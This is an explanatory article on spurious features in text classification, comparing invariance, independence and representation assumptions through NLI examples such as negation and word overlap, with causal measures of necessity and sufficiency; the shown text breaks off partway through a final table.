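# Invariance assumptions for spurious correlations: when a text classifier should ignore a feature, and when it should not

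## Spurious features and the three assumptions made about them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers collect texts with the correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers match those labels as often as possible. The classifier can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels, including some that hold only in that collection. When a classifier depends on one of these, researchers call it a spurious correlation.

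The term "spurious feature" covers two different situations. The first occurs in the review "Titanic is great." Famous films tend to get good reviews, so the word "Titanic" may well predict a positive label in the training data. But it has no bearing on whether this review is positive, since "Ip Man is great" is just as favourable. The second occurs in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The correct label is contradiction, and the word "not" also predicts contradiction in the usual training data. In this case, though, the label depends on the word, because removing "not" would remove the contradiction.

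*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses both examples to argue that researchers have given two different problems the same name. A classifier should ignore "Titanic" altogether, but it has to take "not" into account without predicting "contradiction" every time the word appears. The usual remedies for spurious correlations rest on assumptions that suit "Titanic", and a practitioner needs to know what happens to them when the feature is "not".

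### Notation and basic terms

X is the text and Y is its correct label, while lowercase x and y are a particular text and label. Then p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label of x. It is near 0 or 1 for most texts and in between where careful readers disagree. If seven in ten readers would call a lukewarm review positive, p(positive|x) is 0.7. The classifier's prediction is f(X). S is the feature suspected of being spurious. For example, S could be 1 when a review mentions "Titanic" and 0 otherwise.

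A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the label by itself. The core features are the parts of the input that together do determine it, such as "great" in "Titanic is great". This definition of a spurious feature is broad, close to the one Joshi and colleagues use, and covers both "Titanic" and "not". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for attributes that are "non-predictive" of the label, which fits "Titanic" well but does not cover "not". Under the broad definition, "Titanic" is an irrelevant feature because changing it does not change the correct label. "Not" is a necessary feature because changing it often changes the correct label, though the word does not determine the label alone.

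*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a conference talk (He, 2022), gives three hypotheses for the premise "I love dogs". "I don't love dogs" contradicts the premise, "I don't love cats" is neutral, and "I don't love dog-haters" counts as entailed. All three contain a negation, but each has a different label because the label depends on the negation together with its context, here the thing not loved. Such a combination is a composite feature. Another example is "not good" in a review.

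A spurious feature lowers a classifier's accuracy when the classifier moves from its training data to deployment data, the texts it is used on. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with a classifier that finds diagnoses in patient records. Its developers train it on records from several hospitals, and its accuracy drops at other hospitals because it relies on formatting markers. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. The hospital is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the feature (formatting) and the label (diagnosis) that makes them correlate though neither affects the other.

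Suppose hospital A finds the condition in 80 of its 100 records and puts a standard header on 90% of them, regardless of diagnosis. Hospital B finds the condition in 20 of its 100 records and puts the header on 10%, also regardless of diagnosis. In the pooled 200 records, 74% of those with the header show the condition, compared with 26% of those without it. Within hospital A the share is 80% with or without the header, and within hospital B it is 20% either way. The condition Y and the header S are therefore dependent overall but independent given the hospital H. This is conditional independence, written Y ⊥ S | H, while plain independence is written Y ⊥ S. At a third hospital that uses the header differently, the header may not predict the condition at all, or may predict its absence.

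Such a correlation can arise from confounding or from selection. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of selection in which a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews, but horror films do only when they are excellent, then genre will predict score in the sample.

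We can separate these correlations from a real dependence of the label on the feature by asking whether editing the feature would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a collection whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. An edit that sets a feature to a value regardless of what would normally have produced it is called an intervention, written do(S = s). If S = 1 means that a review contains "pizza", confounding makes p(y | S = 1) differ from p(y | do(S = 1)), because the first describes reviews that happen to mention pizza and the second describes reviews into which somebody has put the word.

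### The three assumptions

Remedies for spurious correlations start from one of three claims about S. To state them, we write x and x′ for two versions of one text that differ only in the feature, such as the Titanic and Ip Man reviews. We write φ(X) for the model's internal representation of the text, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the label. That list has 1,024 entries in RoBERTa-large, the language model Joshi and colleagues use in most of their experiments.

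| Assumption | In words | In symbols | Remedy it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Changing only the feature leaves the label's distribution unchanged | p(y∣x) = p(y∣x′) for any x and x′ that differ only in S | Penalise predictions that change between x and x′ |
| Independence | Knowing the feature tells one nothing about the label | Y ⊥ S | Balance the training data until the label no longer correlates with S |
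| Representation | The internal representation can be free of the feature and still serve the task | φ(X) ⊥ S, with φ(X) still good enough to predict Y | Erase S from φ(X) |

One of the three assumptions is about how a label changes when a text is edited, another is about how often labels and features occur together in a population of texts, and the third is about what a trained model stores. They are different assumptions, even though each looks like a way of saying "the feature should not matter".

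The invariance assumption is about the correct label. Veitch and colleagues call the corresponding property of a classifier counterfactual invariance. Let X(s) be the text as it would have been with the feature set to s and all else the same; a classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′. Veitch and colleagues point out that this requirement concerns predicted labels, while people's intuitions about tests that change a feature come from how true labels behave. If the correct label does differ between X(s) and X(s′), a classifier that gives both the same label must get at least one of them wrong, so penalizing a classifier for changing its prediction is safe only where the invariance assumption holds.

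Independence means that the labels occur with the same frequencies whether or not the spurious feature is present. This is false in the training data, where the feature predicts the label, so the assumption has to be about the data on which the classifier should work. Gardner and colleagues (2021) took the strongest position. As Eisenstein recounts, they argued that in language understanding every correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, because context can reverse the contribution of any word. For example, "amazing" usually counts as praise, but not in "the pizza was the furthest possible thing from amazing". Subsampling or reweighting the examples can balance the training data to satisfy the assumption. In a balanced NLI set, hypotheses containing "not" would have the same mix of entailment, neutral and contradiction as those without it.

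The representation assumption has two conditions. The representation must be independent of S, written φ(X) ⊥ S, and it must still be good enough for the task. The first condition is trivial on its own, because a model that maps every text to the same list of numbers satisfies it but can predict nothing. The second condition rules out such models. To check the first condition, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict S from φ(X). If the probe does no better than guessing, they take the feature to be gone, at least in any form that this probe could find.

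### Two readings of "p(y|x) is invariant"

In the table above, invariance is a claim about two versions of one input. A large neighbouring literature on robustness uses almost the same words for a claim about data sources. There, invariance means that p(y|x), or p(y|φ(x)), is the same in the training data as in deployment, or at hospital A as at hospital B.

The oldest form of this second claim is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs differs between training and deployment but the label distribution for any given input stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method of the same name that relies on a more demanding form. Its motivating example is a classifier of cows and camels, where 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on green pasture and 90% do in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass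 is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a sign that it will not last. The method looks for a representation φ for which the same final classifier is optimal in every source, or "environment". With the usual loss functions, this amounts to requiring that the expected label given φ(x) be equal in all environments.

They illustrate the idea with a small numerical example in which a variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while regressing Y on X₂ gives 10/10.5 (about 0.95) in the first and 20/20.5 (about 0.98) in the second. This small change shows that X₂ is the unreliable predictor. If something other than Y sets X₂ in a new environment, to a million for example, the error of a rule that relies on X₂ can grow without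 limit.

Stability across sources and invariance to edits don't imply each other. In NLI, a careful reader gives the pair about the differential the same label whether it comes from a government report or a telephone call, so p(y|x) can be stable across sources even though deleting "not" changes the label. Conversely, if one review site counts three stars as positive and another counts them as negative, the same lukewarm text has different labels on the two sites, even though replacing one film title with another doesn't change the label on either. "Invariance assumption" here always refers to the comparison between versions of one input.

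The two readings also require different data. Feder and colleagues note that comparing versions requires either edited pairs or a record of S for every example, while comparing sources requires data from several labelled environments, possibly many. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tried the second approach on NLI, first with synthetic data, then with natural data and an artificial bias, and finally with natural data and natural biases. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) still uses the across-environments definition and discusses a variant that infers the environments when they are unlabelled.

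### How the problem came up in NLI

NLI became the standard test bed because of how its large datasets were made. For SNLI (2015) and the more varied MultiNLI (2018, also MNLI), crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradiction.

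People who write several sentences per premise fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well those habits predict the label by training a simple bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always guessing the most frequent label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI, and a classifier given only one of the two sentences should do little better, because the task is to relate them. Entailed hypotheses often contained generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the guidelines' own example. Neutral hypotheses often added purposes and causes, and contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

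This was not limited to two datasets. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten NLI datasets, as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports. The clues also helped models that did see the premise. The best of the three such models that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others.

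That paper remarks that the artifacts are a fault in the proportions of the sample and do not make any single example wrong, which bears directly on the choice of a remedy. For instance, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict its premise, in which she is selling them.

A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied word overlap in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They considered a classifier that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Given the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", it would be right for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and wrong for "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI does little to discourage this shortcut, since 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care",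 "I care"), so a model could fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation. To find out what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set (test examples on which a given shortcut gives wrong answers). The shortcut fails on half of its 30,000 template-generated pairs, and BERT, then a leading language model, got most of that half wrong.

### A running case with three features

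The experiments of Joshi and colleagues test all three assumptions on one task. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned (given further training) on MNLI. The study dates from 2022 and the model from 2019, so newer systems may score differently, but the relation between each feature and the correct label is a fact about the task and does not depend on the model.

The irrelevant feature is artificial. Following the set-up of Dranker, He and Belinkov, the experimenters add or delete "!!" at the end of hypotheses until a quarter of the training examples have it and 90% of those are labelled neutral. A classifier that predicts "neutral" whenever it sees "!!" is therefore right on 90% of those examples, but it would be right only about a third of the time if the marks were placed at random in deployment. The experimenters know that no label should depend on the marks because they placed them,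 but such certainty is rare with natural features.

Negation words are the first of the two features on which the label does depend, and they can carry both kinds of correlation at once. "Not" contributes to the meaning that makes a hypothesis a contradiction, but crowd workers also used it more often than they needed to when asked to write a contradiction. A remedy should remove the part of the correlation due to this overuse and keep the part due to meaning. The training data contain few examples from which a model could learn the difference. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training examples, or 0.7%. That count uses the list "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing", which omits "not", so entailments with any sort of negation are presumably more common. The value of S therefore depends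 on which words one chooses to count.

Word overlap, the remaining feature, is a relation between the two sentences, so an editor can't delete it like a word. Joshi and colleagues call overlap high when more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, and low when fewer than 20% do. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) summarizes earlier findings that high overlap goes with entailment in the training data, and low overlap with neutral. Lowering the overlap usually means introducing a word with a new meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with a synonym would also have lowered the overlap but kept the label, so the effect of the edit depends on the replacement.

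## Deciding whether the label depends on the feature

Before choosing a remedy, a practitioner has to decide whether the suspected feature is irrelevant or necessary to the label. They can do this before training a classifier by editing only the feature and checking whether the correct label changes. The feature's correlation with the label is not enough to decide, because "Titanic" and "not" may predict their labels equally well in the training data.

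### Two sources of correlation

In the causal model of Joshi and colleagues, a text is a series of words X₁ to Xₙ, and a common cause C influences all of them. C can be the person who writes a review, or the meaning that person wants to express. Each word may in turn influence the label Y, because whoever assigns the label does so by reading the words. A word can then come to correlate with the label along two routes:

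- "Titanic" ← C → "great" → Y. Somebody who reviews a famous film is more likely to write its title and also more likely to praise it. The praise determines the label, and the title has no effect on it.
- "not" → Y. In "It's not good", the word affects the label directly, together with "good".

If famous and obscure films received equally good reviews, "Titanic" would no longer predict the label, but "not" would still affect it however the reviews were collected. The model simplifies by treating the words as independent of one another once C is fixed, and Joshi and colleagues concede that grammar makes this assumption false.

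In NLI, negation words correlate with contradiction both because of how crowd workers write hypotheses and because of what the words mean. Workers asked for a contradiction often negate the premise, so the request is a common cause of the negation word and of the other words that make the hypothesis false. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) found that "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI, always in a contradiction. He attributes this to convenience, since "Nobody is in a pool" is an easy false sentence to write for the premise "A boy in a large pool". But the meaning of "nobody" also makes that sentence false, because the premise would entail the hypothesis if "somebody" replaced "nobody".

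Counts like these do not distinguish between the two sources. In the same data, 93% of the hypotheses with "no one" are contradictions, but so are 93% of those with "at home" and 85% of those with "a cat". Even a share of 100% does not mean that the words are enough to determine the label. Román Jaimes used the language model GPT-5-mini to rewrite premises so that the same hypothesis received a different label. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" is entailed if the premise describes an empty pool. In the original and rewritten pairs combined, the most predictive word sequences appeared with their usual label exactly half the time.

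The correlation is weaker in MultiNLI, the training data of the running case. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a sample with equal numbers of the three labels and found that 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with the 33% expected if there were no correlation. That figure also reflects both the workers' habit and the meaning of the words.

### Necessity and sufficiency

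Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe the direct effect alone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has some other label would give the example the label in question.

For the formulas, let s be the value of the feature S in question, such as the word "not" in a particular position, and let r be the rest of the text, R. Y(S = s) is the label the text would have if somebody set the feature to s. Then, for a single example,

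PN(s, y | r) = p( Y(S ≠ s) ≠ y | S = s, R = r, Y = y )

PS(s, y | r) = p( Y(S = s) = y | S ≠ s, R = r, Y ≠ y )

The part after the bar describes the example as it is, and the part before it describes the outcome of the edit. Averaging over the contexts in which the feature occurs with the label gives one number per feature and label:

PN(s, y) = Σᵣ PN(s, y | r) · p(r | S = s, Y = y)

PS is averaged in the same way, over contexts that lack both the feature and the label. An irrelevant feature has low PN and low PS. A necessary feature has high PN but low PS, because it produces the label only in the right context.

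Both measures come from the theory of causation. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) discusses necessity, which a plaintiff must show in a lawsuit by proving that the damage would not have occurred without the defendant's action. Sufficiency concerns how likely a healthy person would have been to fall ill if exposed to some hazard. Pearl uses oxygen as an example of something that is necessary but not sufficient. A fire would not have broken out without oxygen in the room, yet we would hardly give the oxygen as the explanation, since rooms containing oxygen do not normally burn. Similarly, the word "not" can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient for one.

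Pearl's definitions cover causes that are either present or absent. A word has many possible replacements, so "S ≠ s" does not describe a single edit. Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), extended the definitions to features with many values by averaging over the replacements:

p( Y(S ≠ s) ) = Σₛ′ p( Y(S = s′) ) · p(s′ | S ≠ s)

Here s′ runs over every value other than s. Wang and Jordan used PS and PN to evaluate learned representations, mostly of images. PS measured whether a representation is free of spurious features. For example, adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes "dog" the right label, but adding grass does not. PN measured whether the representation avoids redundant features. Joshi and colleagues applied both definitions, including the average over replacements, to words.

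### Why counting labels is not enough

Pearl showed that co-occurrence counts do not in general determine PN or PS. For example, the shares that Ravuru and Srivastava report for MultiNLI imply that about 28% of hypotheses without a negation word are contradictions, compared with 53% of those with one. If negation and contradiction had no common cause, Pearl's bounds would still allow the PN of negation for contradiction to be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.

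We could settle on 0.46 only if adding a negation never turned a contradiction into something else, but it can. In an example from He, the premise "The bird is red" contradicts "The bird is green" but entails "The bird is not green". The workers' habits are also a common cause of the negations and the labels, so even the bounds do not apply. The counts are then compatible with any PN from 0 to 1, because they do not include the labels that the negated hypotheses would have had without their negations. Finding those labels requires removing the negations and checking the results.

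### Estimating necessity by hand

The procedure that Joshi and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of examples that have both the feature and the label it predicts, such as contradictions with a negation word in the hypothesis.
2. Mask the feature and fill the gap with something else that fits the sentence. A masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words, can propose the replacements.
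3. Ask people to label the edited examples.
4. Count the share whose label has changed. This is the estimate of PN.

To estimate PS, one instead takes examples with neither the feature nor the label, inserts the feature, and counts how many gain the label.

Joshi and colleagues work through word overlap with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor". The hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" is entailed, and all of its words occur in the premise. Four rewrites each replace one of them:

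| Hypothesis | Replacement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | actor → teacher | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | paid → liked | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | doctor → guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | The → An | Entailment |

Three of the four rewrites are no longer labeled entailment, so with equal weights the probability of necessity (PN) of high overlap for entailment is 0.75 in this example. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is well below 1, since many pairs with high overlap are not entailments. Word overlap is therefore a necessary feature.

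They also tried the procedure on 20 randomly sampled examples, using RoBERTa-large to fill the gaps and annotating the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the "!!" punctuation. Even if each feature had 20 separate examples, the uncertainty would be large, with ranges of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for negation and 0.5 to 0.85 for overlap. The order of those two therefore means little, but the gap between them and the punctuation is too large to be sampling error. The annotators also knew what they hoped to find, but this probably made little difference because the edits were so plain.

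We can use logic to roughly check the figure for negation. A premise that contradicts "not H" entails H, so deleting a "not" that negates the whole hypothesis always turns a contradiction into an entailment. If every negation worked like this, PN for deletion would be 1, but some do not. Joshi and colleagues give an example with the premise "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will ..." The hypothesis contradicts the premise because of the word "angrily", so deleting the "not" leaves the contradiction in place.

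### How the replacement changes the answer

The 0.75 for word overlap depends on which four rewrites one chooses. PN would be 0 if all the replacements were like "An" for "The", and 1 if all were like "teacher" for "actor". In such an example, PN is the share of replacements that change the meaning. Joshi and colleagues call PN high because a word drawn at random is more likely to be a non-synonym. That is reasonable, but PN then depends on both the feature and the source of replacements, so an estimate should always come with a description of that source.

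Whether an edit changes the feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Each rewrite in the table keeps four of the five words, an overlap of exactly 80%, which is just short of what Joshi and colleagues define as "high". Ravuru and Srivastava include a version of the feature with a 50% cutoff, which none of the four edits would have changed.

Their study also shows how much a different kind of edit can change the result. They asked GPT-4o to remove features such as negation and overlap from NLI pairs while keeping the label, and used Qwen3-32B to reject edits that changed it. A human reviewer then checked 50 accepted NLI edits, five for each of ten features, and found that 45 had kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". Computing PN from these edits would give 0.1, because the procedure selects edits that keep the label.

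Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as "logically independent of the inference relation", which contradicts the view of Joshi and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about what may change along with the feature. "The differential will not grow" can become "The differential will stay flat", which loses the "not" and still contradicts a premise about compounding. But this edit also replaces "grow", and the new words supply the meaning that "not" supplied before. The example shows that a contradiction can do without a negation word, but not that removing the negation word from a given sentence preserves the label. The invariance assumption requires the latter, since it compares texts that differ only in the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot hold every other property of the text fixed. An edit that keeps the other words is the right one for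 deciding whether the label depends on a feature, while rewrites of the whole sentence are better suited to testing whether a classifier depends on particular wording.

PN can also be low when the label does depend on the feature. For example, the premise "A dog runs in a field" contradicts the hypothesis "A cat is outside" under the conventions of SNLI, where annotators treat the premise as a full description of the scene. Replacing "cat" with "horse", "cow" or "rabbit" leaves it a contradiction, so averaging over random animals gives a PN near 0, even though replacing it with "dog" gives an entailment. The invariance assumption applies to any two versions of the text, while PN is an average over many, so a single plausible replacement that changes the label refutes the assumption for that example. Estimating PS helps to catch such cases, because putting "cat" into the hypothesis "A dog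 is outside" turns an entailment into a contradiction.

### Is every word spurious?

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature s for a label y as 1 − PS(s, y), where PS is the probability of sufficiency, and call the feature spurious whenever its spuriousness is above zero. A feature is therefore non-spurious only if it produces the label in every context. Their example of a sufficient feature is the sentence "the movie is brilliant", because adding it to a review is likely to make the review positive. But a negative review could contain "My brother told me the movie is brilliant, and I will never trust him again". If a full sentence of praise is not always sufficient, no single word will be, so every word counts as spurious under this definition.

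They concede that the definition may be too strict for language, since context can arguably modify the effect of any feature and so make all features spurious. This is close to the claim by Gardner and colleagues that all single-word correlations are spurious. They suggest that in practice one may treat a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high, but they propose no cutoff.

A cutoff would not help much in choosing a remedy anyway. "Titanic" has a PS of 0 and so a spuriousness of 1. For a "not" that negates the whole hypothesis, we can again estimate the PS by logic. Adding the "not" turns every entailment into a contradiction but leaves neutral pairs neutral, because a premise that leaves H open also leaves "not H" open. Where entailment and neutral are equally common, the PS for contradiction and the spuriousness are therefore both about 0.5. This spuriousness is lower than that of "Titanic",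 as it should be, but we can't tell from it whether removing the feature would change the label. PN measures that, so the sorting depends mainly on PN, with PS as a check.

### Words whose role depends on the context

Most reviews that mention "Titanic" would keep their label if they mentioned another film instead. Joshi and colleagues point to "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" as an exception. Its label depends on the title, because replacing "Titanic" with the name of a notorious flop would change the review from positive to negative.

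An average hides such cases. If 2% of the positive reviews with "Titanic" use it in a comparison, and half of the replacements would change the label of those reviews, the average PN is only 0.01 and the feature looks irrelevant. Forcing the classifier to ignore film titles would do no harm in 98% of these reviews but would teach it something false in the other 2%. It's therefore worth reading the examples whose label changed before relying on the average. If they have something in common, the feature can be defined more narrowly, for instance as "the title of the film under review", which excludes titles in comparisons. The causal model permits this because its features can be more complex than single words.

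The average also depends on the dataset, since it weights contexts by how often they occur with the feature and the label. When crowd workers write contradictions by negating the premise, the dataset contains many contexts in which "not" determines the label. PN for the same word could well be lower in newspaper text, which has more quotations and subordinate clauses. An estimate from the training data therefore may not hold for the texts on which the classifier will be used.

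### The cost of relabelling

Joshi and colleagues list the labor involved among the method's limitations, because a person must at least review every edited example. A few dozen edits are enough to show that the label depends on a feature like negation. Showing that a feature is irrelevant takes more. If none of 20 edited examples changes its label, the true PN could still be as high as about 0.14, and it takes about 60 without a change to lower that limit to 0.05. With three readers per example, 60 examples require 180 judgements, and estimating PS requires another 180. Different replacements within one text tend to give similar results, so it is better to edit more texts than to try more replacements in each.

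Language models can do part of this work. Ravuru and Srivastava put the cost of a full run on NLI, including the search for features and all the edits, at $9.54. Labelling is the weak point. They tested Qwen3-32B on 1,350 pairs from ChaosNLI, a collection of examples on which people often disagree, each with 100 human labels. The model agreed with the majority about 80% of the time, accepting 72.7% of the correct labels and rejecting 84.1% of the wrong ones. With a judge that made errors at these rates, a true PN of 0 would appear as 0.27, and a true PN of 0.8 as 0.73. The two features would still be distinguishable, but the irrelevant one would appear to affect the label. Error rates on ordinary examples should be lower. A sensible compromise is to have a model make the edits and propose labels, and have people check every case in which the label seems to have changed.

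Some researchers avoid relabelling by computing the probabilities from existing data under additional assumptions. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) applies PN and PS to the individual numbers in a classifier's last layer, to give more weight to those that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. This may improve a classifier, but it offers little help in deciding whether a given word is irrelevant, because an annotator cannot edit such a number in a text.

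Often no experiment is needed. Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the task is usually enough to judge whether PN is high or low, and for "!!" or "not" it clearly is. The edits are worth making when the feature is unfamiliar, people disagree about it, or its role might vary with context. The table lists the possible outcomes.

| What happens to the correct label | Example | Sort the feature as | Invariance assumption |
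|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement changes it, and inserting the feature never produces it | "!!" after a hypothesis | Irrelevant | Holds |
| Replacing the feature often changes it; inserting the feature produces it only in some contexts | "not" in a hypothesis | Necessary | Fails |
| Synonyms preserve it, but other replacements change it | High word overlap | Necessary | Holds only between synonyms |
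| It changes only in one recognisable kind of context | "Titanic", in comparisons | Irrelevant, once the definition excludes that context | Holds for the narrower feature |
| Replacing the feature changes it, and inserting the feature nearly always produces it | "The movie is brilliant" | Not spurious in practice | Fails, and no remedy is needed |

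## Which of the three assumptions can hold together

We can determine whether the invariance assumption holds by editing a feature and relabelling the text. This doesn't show whether the label is independent of the feature, because that also depends on how often writers combine the feature with other words. Eisenstein separates the two questions with a toy grammar, a small set of rules that generates sentences with fixed probabilities. These probabilities let us calculate exactly how well each word predicts the label.

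### The toy grammar

Every sentence in the grammar has a dish, a linking phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was / great". The label Y is the sentiment, which depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective phrase. "Was great" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" are negative. Readers might call "wasn't disappointing" lukewarm, but Y can only be positive or negative.

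One rule picks the dish and the sentiment together:

| Dish | Sentiment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Positive | (1 + α)/4 |
| Sushi | Negative | (1 + α)/4 |
| Pizza | Negative | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | Positive | (1 − α)/4 |

The parameter α lies between −1 and 1. It is above zero when the reviewers prefer pizza and below zero when they prefer sushi.

Two more rules determine the wording. A positive sentence gets "was" and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negation and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence gets "was" and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negation and a positive adjective ("wasn't great"). So β₊ and β₋ are the shares of positive and negative sentences without a negation. Eisenstein allows a symbol in the grammar to sometimes produce a word that belongs to another symbol, such as "sushi" from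 the symbol for pizza. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that this never happens.

### Invariance without independence

Half of all sentences are about pizza whatever the value of α, since (1 + α)/4 + (1 − α)/4 = 1/2. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore

P(positive | pizza) = ((1 + α)/4) / (1/2) = (1 + α)/2.

With α = 0.6 this is 0.8, and for sushi it is 0.2. The dish is a good predictor of the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, because the rest of the sentence determines it. Invariance therefore holds for the dish at every value of α, while independence holds only at α = 0.

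A classifier that used only the dish would be right 80% of the time on these reviews, but 20% of the time on reviews by people who prefer sushi just as strongly (α = −0.6). Eisenstein thinks this kind of change is much more likely than a change in what "great" means, because how often people use words together varies more between domains than what the words mean.

The example also corrects a claim by Joshi and colleagues. They write that if a feature's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) are both zero, p(Y | S = s) is uniform, meaning that every label is equally likely given the feature. "Pizza" has a PN and a PS of zero here, yet 80% of the sentences that contain it are positive. To find the missing condition, write r for the rest of the text:

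p(y | S = s) = Σᵣ p(y | s, r) · p(r | s)

If the feature never affects the label, p(y | s, r) is the same for every s. But p(r | s) can vary, because people who write about pizza choose different adjectives from people who write about sushi. If somebody inserted the dishes at random, p(r | s) would equal p(r), and the dish alone would not help predict the label. The claim therefore holds only if there is no confounding and no selection. Even then, p(y | s) is uniform only if the labels are equally common overall. If 70% of all reviews were positive, 70% of the pizza reviews would be too.

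In Joshi and colleagues' example, "Titanic" has a PN and PS of zero. This contradicts the unconditional claim, but they state the condition elsewhere in the paper.

### Independence without invariance

When β₊ = β₋ = 0.9, one in ten sentences of each label contains a negation, so negation is independent of the label. Invariance still fails, because deleting the negation from any sentence that has one reverses the sentiment.

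The adjective remains informative at these values. A positive adjective occurs in 90% of the positive sentences ("was great") and 10% of the negative ones ("wasn't great"), so P(positive | positive adjective) = 0.9. The adjective becomes uninformative only if positive adjectives are equally common in positive and negative sentences, which requires β₊ = 1 − β₋. If β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.1, for example, reviewers usually write "was great" when they are pleased and "wasn't great" when they are not, and seldom use a negative adjective. The adjective then does not help predict the label, but 90% of the sentences with a negation are negative.

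Eisenstein shows that negation and adjective are both uninformative only at β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. Half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must then contain a negation, and no ordinary collection of reviews comes close to that. The adjective alone is uninformative only when β₊ = 1 − β₋, which also requires a negation in half of all sentences, because the share of sentences with a negation is 1 − (β₊ + β₋)/2.

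If the dish is to be uninformative too, α must be zero. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) assumes that p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every individual feature xᵢ, which is true of the toy grammar only at this setting. A larger grammar would add further conditions, so Eisenstein expects full independence to be extremely rare in real language.

Even there, changing either the negation or the adjective reverses the label. This makes it hard to justify calling negation spurious and "great" legitimate, since the two play parallel roles in the grammar. Neither invariance nor independence distinguishes them, and a developer could balance the data to make either feature uninformative. Eisenstein suggests that we might have a reason to single out negation when we consider many tasks together, if we prefer each feature to be directly informative about only a few labels. That preference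 concerns what models should learn, and we can't infer it from the data for a single task.

### Four combinations

Two binary features, the suspected feature S and a core feature A, are enough to show how the assumptions combine. "A xor S" is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In the negation example, A = 1 means a positive adjective and S = 1 means a negation, so Y = A xor S is 1 for "was great" and "wasn't disappointing". In the dish example, A is the combined verdict of the linking phrase and adjective.

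Here, the representation assumption means that some φ is independent of S and still determines Y. In the two xor rows, A is independent of S.

| How the label arises | Example | Invariance | Independence | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A, with A independent of S | The dish, when reviewers have no favourite (α = 0) | Holds | Holds | Holds, with φ = A |
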